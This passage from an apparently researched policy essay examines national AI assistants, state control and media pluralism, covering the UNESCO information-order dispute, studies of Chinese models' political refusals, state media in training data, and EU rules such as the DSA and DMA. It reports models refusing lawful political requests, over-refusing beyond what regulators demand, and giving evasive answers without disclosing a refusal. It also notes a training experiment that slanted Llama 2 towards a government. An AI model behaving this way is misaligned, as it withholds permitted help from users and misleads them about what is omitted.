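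A contract could provide that access. It could also require the company to publish all country-specific instructions, give notice before changing them, and keep the old version running while auditors test the new one. If the country paid for local training data, the contract should let it take that data to another supplier.

The strongest guarantee would be a copy of the model's parameters, held by a third party that would release it to the country if the company withdrew or broke its promises. This would give the country some of the independence of an open-weight model. A company would resist this term most, since its parameters are among its most valuable secrets. The US government could also forbid the export.

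The other terms are more realistic, but they would mostly hold the company to limits it had agreed to, and wouldn't give Estonians a rival assistant if they disliked those limits. If only the ministry can enforce the terms, it can also waive them or ask for changes that suit the government, so newspapers and universities would need the right to run the same tests and publish what they find.

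## When the state controls the local assistant

Suppose a government decides that foreign companies have too much influence over what its citizens read. It pays for a national assistant, puts it in schools and on phones, and blocks ChatGPT and Claude. The country no longer depends on companies in California, but citizens who could once choose between several assistants now have only one, and the government decides how it answers questions about the government.

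A country can therefore be independent without giving its citizens a choice, or give them a choice without being independent. It is independent if no foreign company or government can withdraw its assistants or dictate their answers. Its citizens have a choice if someone who distrusts one assistant can turn to another under different control. Portugal has little independence, but its citizens have plenty of choice. China has its own assistants and keeps its citizens from using most others. LeCun's comparison with the press depends on citizens having a choice.

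### The dispute over a new information order

Governments argued over a similar problem in the 1970s. Newspapers and radio stations in poor countries got much of their foreign news from a few Western agencies, which decided what was worth reporting about Zambia or Peru. At a summit in Algiers in 1973, 75 developing countries called for joint action on mass communication. Their programme, which the Soviet bloc supported, became the New World Information and Communication Order.

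*Many voices, one world* (1980), usually called the MacBride report, gives the conclusions of a UNESCO commission led by the Irish politician Seán MacBride. The commission wanted developing countries to depend less on others for news. It asked every government to adopt a communication policy linked to the country's social, cultural, economic and political goals, and to build up news agencies, radio and book publishing. It also wanted laws against concentrated media ownership.

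Opponents feared that governments would use such policies to control the news. Index on Censorship, a London magazine, described the dispute as one between a free press and "the press as a tool of government". The British journalist Rosemary Righter predicted that governments would mobilise the media for national unity and cultural sovereignty. Many critics also accused the movement of wanting to license journalists.

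The accusation about licensing doesn't fit what the commission recommended. MacBride himself wanted a special protected status for journalists, but the commission declined to propose one because some official body would then have to decide who qualified. It also wrote that censorship "should be abolished". The fear about national policies was better founded. The Soviet member, Losev, objected that censorship was a matter for each country's own laws, in effect defending a country's independence but not its citizens' choice. The American member, Abel, called it a "travesty" to discuss limits on monopoly in countries where the state owned all the media.

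UNESCO's members, including the United States, agreed later in 1980 on a compromise that covered both. It called for an end to the harm done by monopolies, "public or private", and for many sources of information, press freedom and respect for each people's cultural identity. The agreement soon broke down. In May 1981, 63 delegates from news organisations in 21 countries met at Talloires in France and urged UNESCO to stop trying to regulate information. The US House of Representatives threatened to withhold the American contribution, about a quarter of UNESCO's budget, if the agency licensed journalists or censored news. President Reagan supported the threat and said the answer to unbalanced news was encouraging "a broad and rich diversity of opinion".

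The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, and Britain followed a year later. Nordenstreng (2010), in *MacBride Report as a Culmination of NWICO*, argues that there was no evidence that UNESCO restricted the flow of news, and that Washington mainly objected to bodies where other countries could outvote it. Nordenstreng, a Finnish media scholar, took part in the negotiations and supported the new order, so this is one side's account. Under a new director, UNESCO dropped the programme in the late 1980s. Its fund for building up media in poor countries never raised enough money. In 1991, African journalists at a UNESCO seminar in Windhoek called for a free, independent and pluralistic press.

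Neither side got what it said it wanted, since poor countries still relied on foreign news agencies and their governments still controlled many of their journalists. American diplomats had offered training, equipment and satellite links, hoping that developing countries would drop their demands for rules on content, which Righter called "trading ideology against cooperation". OpenAI's agreements with ministries resemble that offer, because the country gets a better service and the company keeps control of the model. But a ministry that rejects the offer and builds its own assistant gives its citizens a choice only if it leaves other assistants available.

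### What Chinese assistants may say

China's rules on chatbots show how a government can control private companies' assistants. The Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 238 services that did so in 2024. The agency also audits models and can penalise companies.

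Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

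Switching to English didn't remove most of the difference in refusals between Chinese and American models, which it should have done if the main cause were that Chinese training text contains less about these subjects. The models' country of origin mattered more than the language of the question. The gap was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was a version of ChatGLM from before the Measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its low rate. Pan and Xu say their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

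A later paper, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested lawful, peaceful political requests on 18 topics, such as help with organising a petition. Each request was set in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place by changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28% of those set in a fictional place. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined to help and recommended official channels.

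The models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people, even in support of the government:

| The request | Only expresses an opinion | Organises other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% refused | 53.7% refused |
| Criticises the government | 41.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

This resembles Chinese censorship of social media, which earlier research found to be aimed more at collective action than at criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. They could distinguish criticism from organising, since three of them correctly classified 95% of such criticism when asked. Developers may therefore have chosen to make them refuse too much, because a regulator is likely to punish a forbidden answer but not an unnecessary refusal. When a government delegates censorship to companies in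 this way, they may censor more than it asked them to.

American models also refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, perhaps out of concern for the user's safety. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests, they couldn't distinguish Chinese models' extra caution about politics from chance. The best evidence is therefore how a model's behaviour changes when only the place where the request is set changes, though this doesn't show whether the law, the training text or a company's own caution caused the difference.

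Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and abroad shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. But the models evaded 23% of political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. An evasive answer, like a false one, gives users less reason to look elsewhere than a refusal does. OpenAI, by contrast, promises to tell consumers when local law makes it leave something out.

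*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT also refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. Some of those refusals may only mean that the model didn't recognise the person.

These restrictions could reach other countries through open-weight models. A developer who downloads a model doesn't get the filters that the company runs on its own servers, but every copy starts with any restrictions trained into the parameters. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of filters and training, but they found a smaller gap in the combined results of two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, which together refused 37% of requests set in China and 22% of those set abroad. A South Korean developer who builds on Qwen should therefore test for such refusals before release, and can try to remove them by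 further training.

### State media in foreign models

A government can also influence assistants it doesn't regulate, because companies train them on text that the government controls. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this influence in six linked studies. They began by searching a public collection of web text for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected for its news app. About 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents matched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still leave most of the matching documents in the collection.

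The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on scripted articles. After only 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Training on other Chinese text also made the model's answers more favourable, but by less.

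Commercial models show the pattern you would expect from this experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. More capable models weren't more balanced. An AI judge rated the Chinese answer more favourable 73% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o.

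Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's media, the more favourable American models were to its government when asked in its language instead of English. They have since repeated this comparison with newer models. The result is a correlation, and people in less free countries may write more favourably about their governments for reasons other than state media, including fear. But the training experiment shows that state media can produce this kind of slant.

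The risk is greater for languages with little other text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched large collections of training text for pages from state media, a term that covers both public broadcasters such as the BBC and outlets such as Russia's RT. They separated editorially independent outlets from government-controlled ones.

| Language | Web pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
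|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |

The controlled outlets include the US government's Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe, because the database that Li and colleagues used reclassified their parent agency in 2025. So some of the controlled pages in Uyghur and Belarusian may oppose Beijing and Minsk. Still, a few governments' decisions about what to publish can noticeably change what a model learns in these languages.

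In English, state media make up only about 0.2% of pages, but controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent increase came because independent publishers began blocking the programs that collect web text. Li and colleagues also found that when a model was given a country's state media articles to retrieve before answering, its answers on territorial disputes moved towards that country's claims. A newspaper may have good commercial reasons to keep its articles from AI companies, but doing so leaves those companies with a larger share of text from outlets whose governments want them to be widely read.

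Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the UN's six official languages, then had each model rate how positive its own description was. Models from Western countries described figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably. Models from Arab countries described them less favourably, and differed most from the rest. Answers in Chinese were relatively favourable to people with a pro-China outlook.

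Such differences don't prove government control. A Saudi company's model might describe a feminist critically because of the law, the opinions of the company's customers or the text the model was trained on. Buyl and colleagues also found large differences between American models, and their data date from late 2024. Their comparison supports the view that no assistant is neutral, but the refusals that depend on a place name are much better evidence of political restrictions.

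### Whether several assistants protect a citizen

LeCun can reply that the remedy for a captured national assistant is more assistants. Someone with access to a national assistant and several foreign ones is better protected than someone who has only ChatGPT or only the national one. Pan and Xu's results support him, since American models almost always answered the questions that Chinese models refused, even in Chinese. A model may describe a government too kindly, but if it explains who Liu Xiaobo was, it still gives the user information to start from.

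Prat's pessimistic formula suggests that it would take at least two foreign assistants, each used as much as the state's, to reduce the state's power. If everyone in a country relies only on a state-controlled assistant, the state has all their attention and the maximum power of 1. If they divide their attention equally between that assistant and a foreign one, the state's share falls to a half, but its power is still 1 because half of all attention is enough for maximum power in this model. With two foreign assistants, the state's share is a third and its power is 0.5, and with three its power is 0.33.

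But those figures hold only if the foreign assistants are free of the state's influence. Suppose there are two of them, and a quarter of what they tell people about politics comes from the state's own media. The state's effective share is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, and its power is back to 1. Nobody has measured the true fraction, but foreign assistants that learned from the same state media are a weaker safeguard than the same number of independent ones. A user can partly avoid the problem by also asking in English, but that isn't an option for someone who speaks only Turkmen.

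Having several assistants also protects people only if they can reach them. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Even without a complete ban, a government could keep many people from using foreign assistants by installing the national one on every phone and making the others slow or expensive. Research on Chinese censorship has found that making information slower or harder to get deters many people, even if determined users still find it. Access also depends on foreign suppliers and their governments, as the order against Fable 5 showed.

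Privacy matters more with assistants than with printed newspapers because an assistant's operator can keep every question along with the name of the person who asked it. In a country where people go to prison for organising protests, a foreign assistant is little help if the police can obtain its records or if using it attracts attention. The MacBride commission listed privacy, alongside the right to be informed, among the rights that communication in a democracy requires. An open-weight model on a person's own computer offers the most privacy, but a small model may know less and can't report today's news without going online.

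At least some of the local assistants also need money that the government can't withdraw when it dislikes an answer. That money can be public. All the state-media pages that Li and colleagues found in Māori and Scottish Gaelic came from broadcasters with independent editors. Private ownership doesn't guarantee independence. The capture model predicts that an owner with other businesses to protect will be easy to silence, and the database that Li and colleagues used has a separate category for captured private media. Independence depends mostly on who can appoint the people in charge, dismiss them or cut their budget.

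These conditions are hardest to meet where people need them most. In a democracy with a free press, adding a national assistant to the foreign ones probably makes citizens safer, even if its answers lean towards the government. Under a government that blocks foreign assistants and reads people's messages, the same national assistant adds to the state's power. Speaking the local language well doesn't change this, except by attracting more users.

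### Minorities and the right to decide

A national assistant may also serve the majority at the expense of other groups. Disagreement within a country already makes it hard for an assistant to express "local values", and with a minority's language there is also the question of who decides what counts as correct.

A minority in Taiwan speaks Hakka, a Chinese language with several regional varieties. Many families have switched to Mandarin, and researchers have linked this shift to television, migration away from Hakka districts and marriage outside the group. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) considers how assistants might affect the language. If an assistant handles school and office work better in Mandarin, people may use Hakka less even if they value it as much as before. An assistant that speaks good Hakka could help prevent that, but it could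 also standardise the language.

Suppose a girl writes a story in her village's Hakka, and the assistant corrects it to the variety of Hakka with the most written text. The correction keeps the plot but may remove her grandmother's words and ways of addressing relatives. If thousands of pupils accept such corrections, there will be more Hakka online, but it will be more uniform. The next model will learn from that text and be even less likely to keep the village's words. A test that gives one score for Hakka as a whole could show steady improvement while this happens.

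Chang presents these ideas as eight propositions for others to test, and hasn't measured how assistants have affected Hakka. The closest evidence Chang cites comes from more than 880,000 texts in other languages, where rewriting with AI made people's writing more uniform while keeping the main content. The paper is a good guide to what to measure, such as whether local words survive when an assistant rewrites text that the user didn't ask it to standardise.

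A common standard can also help a language. Textbooks and keyboards are easier to produce with one spelling, and learners may want a single form. The MacBride commission recommended that countries promote all their national languages while choosing some for wider use, and that they simplify and standardise scripts in some cases. It left those choices mainly to national governments. Chang wants the speakers to have real authority over such choices. Chang thinks they should decide who may collect their recordings and texts, what developers may use them for, which answers count as errors and whether material can be withdrawn. On this view, a ministry that invites Hakka speakers to comment on a finished assistant hasn't given them any control.

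Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud and used the recordings to build speech-recognition software. It kept control of the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which reserves their use for purposes that benefit Māori. The broadcaster could therefore develop the technology without handing the recordings to a large company or a ministry.

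Speech recognition is a much smaller task than building an assistant, and most communities don't have their own broadcaster. Te Hiku also works in a country that lets it operate independently, a freedom Uyghurs in China couldn't expect. An assistant from Beijing that spoke excellent Uyghur would add to the languages that assistants support, but the government would still decide what it told Uyghurs about their history.

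Community control doesn't settle every disagreement either. Chang points out that recognised experts and speakers of the dominant variety may take over the decisions, and that people may disagree about what authentic Hakka is. An assistant could offer several varieties and let users choose, which would leave fewer of those disputes for a committee to decide. That would require recordings and texts from the smaller varieties, whose speakers would need a say in how developers use the material.

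## Laws and public measures to keep assistants varied

A government can influence which assistants its people use without building or censoring one. It can limit who owns the companies that supply assistants, require phone companies to allow rival assistants on their phones, inspect the answers assistants give, and fund the text and reporting they rely on. The European Union has gone furthest with such measures, mostly through laws it wrote for the press, search engines and phones.

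### Media ownership

Most of the European Media Freedom Act has applied since August 2025. Article 22, which is meant to disperse power, requires every EU country to have its authorities assess mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism or editorial independence. The assessments must take "the online environment" into account.

Seipp, Helberger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Between the cracks* that the rule applies only if at least one of the merging companies is a "media service provider", such as a newspaper or broadcaster. Under this rule, the French authorities would have to consider the effect on public debate if OpenAI bought Le Monde, but probably not if it bought Mistral, though the second purchase might leave far more people getting their answers from one company. The rule also doesn't cover growth without mergers, which is mainly how ChatGPT gained its users.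 It probably wouldn't cover a licence that gave OpenAI a newspaper's archive without changing the paper's owner, either.

Under the Act's preamble, some very large platforms may count as media service providers because they exercise editorial control. A regulator could argue the same about a company that writes an assistant's standing instructions. But Seipp and colleagues cite a warning that treating platforms as media would make the merger rules very hard to apply. They are more interested in a separate law that would impose duties such as fair negotiation, as in telecommunications, on companies whose technology other organisations depend on.

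The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, defines media more broadly. Its 2011 recommendation covers anyone who spreads content to potentially large numbers of people while keeping editorial control or oversight. *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment* (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026) lists six criteria for deciding how far media standards should apply to an organisation: intention to act as media, purpose, editorial control, professional standards, reach and public expectations. ChatGPT clearly has the reach, and OpenAI's rules for its answers resemble editorial control. But OpenAI doesn't present itself as a news organisation or follow a journalists' code. The recommendation allows for such mixed cases, so an assistant's maker could have some of a newspaper's duties without all of its privileges.

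These recommendations aren't binding. The Council's 2025 guidance on generative AI warns of less diverse expression, personalised persuasion and new gatekeepers, and calls for human oversight and accountability. A committee of experts is working on pluralism online. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind member states, has begun to address algorithms. In a 2025 case that Google brought against Russia, it held that companies that curate content have duties of care, which may increase with their reach.

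### Language models as media technology

In *LLMs as media technology*, Bouché, Helberger and colleagues (2025) define media technology as any tool that helps people produce, distribute or consume journalism, and argue that language models now fit the definition. For example, the German tabloid Bild has a chatbot called Hey_, and the Dutch site NU.nl offered one for questions about the American election.

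The EU's AI Act treats language models mainly as a source of risk. It presumes that a model could pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold roughly indicates a model's abilities, but not whether readers get more than one account of an event such as a strike.

Calling the models media technology would bring in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that Article 10 protects the means of spreading information as well as its content. In 1990 it applied this principle to equipment for receiving foreign broadcasts, and later to hyperlinks and to websites that Turkey had blocked. It also rejected the argument that a state may block a new medium because people still have an older one. In one case, it required a state to protect a family whose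 private landlord had forbidden them to install reception equipment.

If the Court treated language models the same way, a government that banned newspapers from using a foreign open-weight model would have to show that the ban was lawful and necessary. The landlord case could matter even more, because if it applied to digital technology, a state might have to step in when a dominant developer cut off a newspaper that had criticised the company. No court seems to have extended the case that far, but Bouché and colleagues see no reason why one shouldn't, especially now that a few companies control the best models.

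The Court also regards the state as the ultimate guarantor of pluralism, but this doesn't give individuals an enforceable right to it. A Frisian speaker would struggle to win a case for a Frisian assistant, but the Dutch government could cite pluralism to defend a law that restricted a dominant supplier.

The argument concerns journalists' use of language models, so it is less useful to a pupil who asks ChatGPT about the Ottoman Empire. It also binds states, not OpenAI. It would be most useful to a newspaper or broadcaster that wanted to run its own assistant and faced a hostile government.

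### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules. Those rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million.

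From January 2027, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) will require OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT creates, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the law lists harm to media pluralism as one of these risks. They think the assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources, and how this affects publishers' visibility.

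Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the EU's designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves web pages, not the chat function. A question about yesterday's vote in parliament will probably trigger a search, but ChatGPT may answer a question about a massacre 40 years ago from what it learned in training, without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that such answers could also be covered, because OpenAI must assess "related systems", which may include the chat function.

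Access to data could be the most useful part. Outside testers have to guess what people ask, but OpenAI's records could show which outlets ChatGPT cites to real users in Estonian or Portuguese. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated systems, is already using the same right of access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

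### What a regulator can measure

Dragomir wants media regulators to map five layers of each AI system: training data, models, compute (the chips and data centres), interfaces and alignment. He uses "alignment" to mean the decisions that affect what a system will say, refuse or treat as authoritative.

He sorts the information into three tiers by how easily a regulator can get it. Tier 1 is information observable from outside, such as the sources in an answer. Tier 2 is partly observable information, such as cloud contracts, and a regulator may need disclosure or an investigation to learn more. Tier 3, which includes full training data and internal rules, is mostly hidden.

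Suppose a Dutch regulator asks an assistant, "What did parliament pass yesterday?", which is one of Dragomir's examples. The assistant correctly summarises a new housing law and cites only the government's press release.

| Layer | What the regulator wants to know | How easily it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Does the answer link to independent reporting or to the opposition's response? | Tier 1: ask the question and record the answer |
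| Training data | Which Dutch publishers have licensed their articles or blocked the company's crawler? | Tier 1 for licences and blocks, tier 3 for the full training text |
| Alignment | Does the company make its model favour official sources? | Tier 3: repeated questions can reveal a pattern but not its cause |
| Models | Whose model wrote the answer, and which other Dutch services use it? | Tier 2: company disclosures |
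| Compute | Whose data centres does the service depend on? | Tier 2: company disclosures |

A fact-checker would approve the answer, but the user hasn't learned that tenants' groups opposed the law or that an economist doubts it will lower rents.

One narrow answer could be chance, so Dragomir proposes asking all the main assistants a standard set of questions at regular intervals, in regional as well as national languages. In the Netherlands, that would include Frisian. Suppose an assistant gives 48 answers in each language, each about a different day in parliament, and cites an independent newsroom in 60% of the Dutch answers and 40% of the Frisian ones. The gap would be twice its standard error, so it would probably not be due to chance.

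The regulator would then look for the cause. Dragomir suggests a confidential yearly survey of publishers, which might show that the Frisian newsrooms have no licence and lack the technical skill to tell whether AI companies copy their articles. In that case, they would need help with both. If the newsrooms had blocked the crawlers themselves, the regulator would have much less reason to blame the assistant. If every service built on the same model had the same gap, the regulator should question the model's developer.

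Such measurements can help with all three of LeCun's aims, but they don't oblige a company to change anything. Dragomir has drawn up plans for seven countries, including the Netherlands, but hasn't yet collected the data. He also proposes a public register of each country's main assistants, with their owners, underlying models and known agreements with publishers. Starting with tier 1 makes sense, because a regulator that waited for the full training data might wait for years. The regulator would have to keep some of its questions secret so that companies couldn't prepare for them.

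### Phones, defaults and search data

A local assistant has little chance if it can't do the same things on a phone as Google's assistant, Gemini. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced two binding decisions under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital companies. According to BTW Media, one decision gives rival assistants access to 11 Android functions, including voice activation and the ability to act across apps, on terms comparable with Gemini's. Most of the changes are due by August 2027.

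The Commission's draft gave sending an email and ordering food as examples of what rivals should be able to do. People tend to take political questions to the assistant they use for everyday tasks, so they may not take them to a Dutch assistant that can't send an email.

Google keeps some control over access because the final decision restricts five functions to assistants that pass Google's certification process. *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), a legal analysis, criticises this restriction.

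The other decision requires Google to share anonymised data on searches, rankings and clicks with rival search engines, including chatbots that search the web. Sharing is due to begin in January 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *European Commission imposes new binding rules on Google* (2026). An Estonian company could use the data to learn which pages Estonians found helpful. But if Google removes rare searches to protect privacy, small languages will probably lose the largest share of their data.

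Both decisions bind only Google, and the companies best placed to benefit include OpenAI and Anthropic. The decisions could therefore spread power among Californian companies without doing much to support local culture.

The Digital Markets Act doesn't list generative AI among the services it covers, but Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* argues that the Act can still apply where an AI product counts as a "virtual assistant" or forms part of a listed service such as a search engine. Crofts's *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commission was collecting figures on how many people use assistants from companies including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Commission had not designated ChatGPT under the Act by September, but Vermeulen and Lemoine thought designation no longer looked far-fetched.

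In October 2025 Britain's competition authority gave Google a special status in search that lets the authority impose rules on the company. The status covered AI Overviews but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed that Google offer users a choice of search engines and let publishers keep their articles out of AI Overviews.

A choice screen lets people choose a service when they first use a device, instead of giving them the manufacturer's default. The Digital Markets Act provides for choice screens for virtual assistants, but only once the European Commission has designated the assistant. An American court took a milder approach in September 2025, when it barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute Gemini but allowed it to keep paying for placement.

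A choice screen has to move many people before it reduces the leading company's power. Suppose everyone relies entirely on the same assistant, which came with their phone. If the screen leads 30% of them to switch to others, the first assistant keeps 70% of attention and, in Prat's pessimistic model, still has the maximum power of 1. If 60% switch, its power falls to 0.67. Each user still has only one source, though, and may not notice what it omits. An easy way to ask a second assistant the same question would help.

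Data portability makes it easier to switch assistants. An assistant that remembers someone's illnesses, job and unfinished projects is hard to replace, even if its owner starts to slant its answers. EU data protection law already entitles people to a reusable copy of personal data they have provided, but it doesn't clearly cover the conclusions an assistant has drawn about them. The copy also helps only if the new assistant can use it.

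### Language data, grants and public contracts

Governments have been more willing to pay for linguistic variety than to require it. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries using data up to September 2025. It found that 52 had government initiatives on cultural and linguistic identity in AI, and 47 had policy frameworks on the subject. Most of these frameworks promote diversity in general terms. Few require developers to train on diverse data or adapt their systems to local languages, and hardly any deal with AI's effect on minority languages or offer a remedy to people whose culture a system misrepresents.

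Singapore is spending 70 million Singapore dollars on models for South-East Asia, building on SEA-LION, an earlier family of models that supports 13 regional languages. It also tested the safety of AI systems in ten Asia-Pacific languages and found that safeguards were easier to defeat in regional languages than in English. New Zealand tells its public agencies to consult Māori tribes and assess how generative AI affects them. Germany supports a project that tracks how well leading models handle up to 200 languages, which could help other governments decide where to spend money.

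Published language data helps users and cultures, but OpenAI can use it too. To disperse power, a government has to support several independent suppliers. The European Commission has announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including very large computing centres. A country with a much smaller budget could still pay for several modest models, since Motif spent only about $15 million on computing. Four $15 million grants to a university, a broadcaster and two companies would do more for variety than one grant of $60 million. An independent body should award the grants for several years at a time, so that a minister couldn't withdraw the money after an assistant gave an unwelcome answer.

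Governments can also set conditions when they buy assistants for schools, clinics and tax offices. A contract could require answers in minority languages, links to sources and outside testing. These terms bind only companies that want the contract, but governments can set them without a new law. A ministry could buy from two suppliers that use different base models, which would help keep the second supplier in business.

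The public often can't see these purchases. Adams and colleagues found that fewer than one country in five requires its government to disclose the algorithmic systems it uses. A citizen who asks a question on a ministry's website may therefore have no way to find out whose model produced the answer.

A public broadcaster could run its own assistant. Unlike most suppliers of assistants, it employs reporters, and in many countries it already has a duty to present a range of views. Its assistant would give people an alternative to the commercial ones, provided the government doesn't choose the broadcaster's editors.

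### Paying for journalism

Assistants depend on reporters for news, no matter who owns the assistants. AI companies have begun to pay some publishers for articles. OpenAI signed agreements with Germany's Axel Springer in 2023 and with Rupert Murdoch's News Corp in 2024. The terms of such deals often stay confidential.

Dragomir cites research by Radsch and Montoya, which found that direct deals go mainly to large, well-known publishers with good lawyers. These deals largely leave out local, indigenous and non-English journalism. AI companies may use such articles without paying, or the articles may never appear in answers. Brogi and Albanesi note that the technology companies mostly decide which languages and regions to include.

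Publishers without a deal may also lose readers. Dragomir describes a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits without an AI summary and 8% of those with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1% of the time. Summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because people may search for different things when summaries appear. If a Frisian newspaper closes for lack of income, every assistant loses a source of reporting.

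Small publishers could negotiate together, as some in Denmark have tried. A government could also force technology companies to bargain with publishers, as Australia has, but Seipp and colleagues warn that the resulting payments can favour the largest publishers and leave newsrooms dependent on the companies that pay them. Another proposal is a levy on commercial AI services to fund journalism in general, without pricing each use of an article.

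The effect of a levy would depend on how the government shared out the money. Suppose the levy raises €10 million and a Frisian newspaper receives one in every 10,000 citations. If the government divides all the money by citations, the newspaper gets €1,000. If it divides half equally among 200 newsrooms and the rest by citations, the newspaper gets €25,500, which might pay for a part-time reporter. However, somebody would have to decide which newsrooms qualify for the equal share.

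### Who regulates, and who can afford to comply

That decision raises the most serious objection to public measures, which is that they let officials judge content. Dragomir himself warns that a government could use "source diversity" as an excuse to pressure independent media, or draw up a partisan list of trusted sources. He wants an independent body to do the measuring, with published methods, a right of appeal and no official list of approved outlets.

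Rules on ownership, access to phones and disclosure carry less of this risk because they don't depend on what assistants say. Assessments of media pluralism still carry some of it, since somebody has to decide how narrow a range of sources is too narrow. Even rules that ignore content need an honest regulator. The Media Freedom Act relies on national authorities to assess mergers, and Hungary's 2011 media law limited the independence of its media authorities. Where the government controls the regulator, citizens may be safer if the regulator has no power over assistants.

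Cost is an easier objection to answer. Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were carrying out their AI frameworks in 66% of cases in richer countries and 45% in the Global South, so many governments already struggle to apply the rules they have. But governments could share tests. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, for example, could use one set in Swahili, and tier 1 of Dragomir's framework requires little more than questions, records and people who know the language.

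Regulation can also protect the companies it is meant to restrain, because a company like OpenAI can pay for lawyers, auditors and news licences much more easily than a university in Tartu can. A levy based on revenue would spare the university, but a compulsory fee for every article might shut its assistant down.

The Digital Services Act avoids much of this problem by reserving its strictest duties for very large services. But its threshold counts users across the whole EU, so a company could answer every Estonian's questions and still fall far below it. A second threshold, based on the share of each country's population that uses an assistant, would cover such a company and still exempt the small suppliers that variety depends on.
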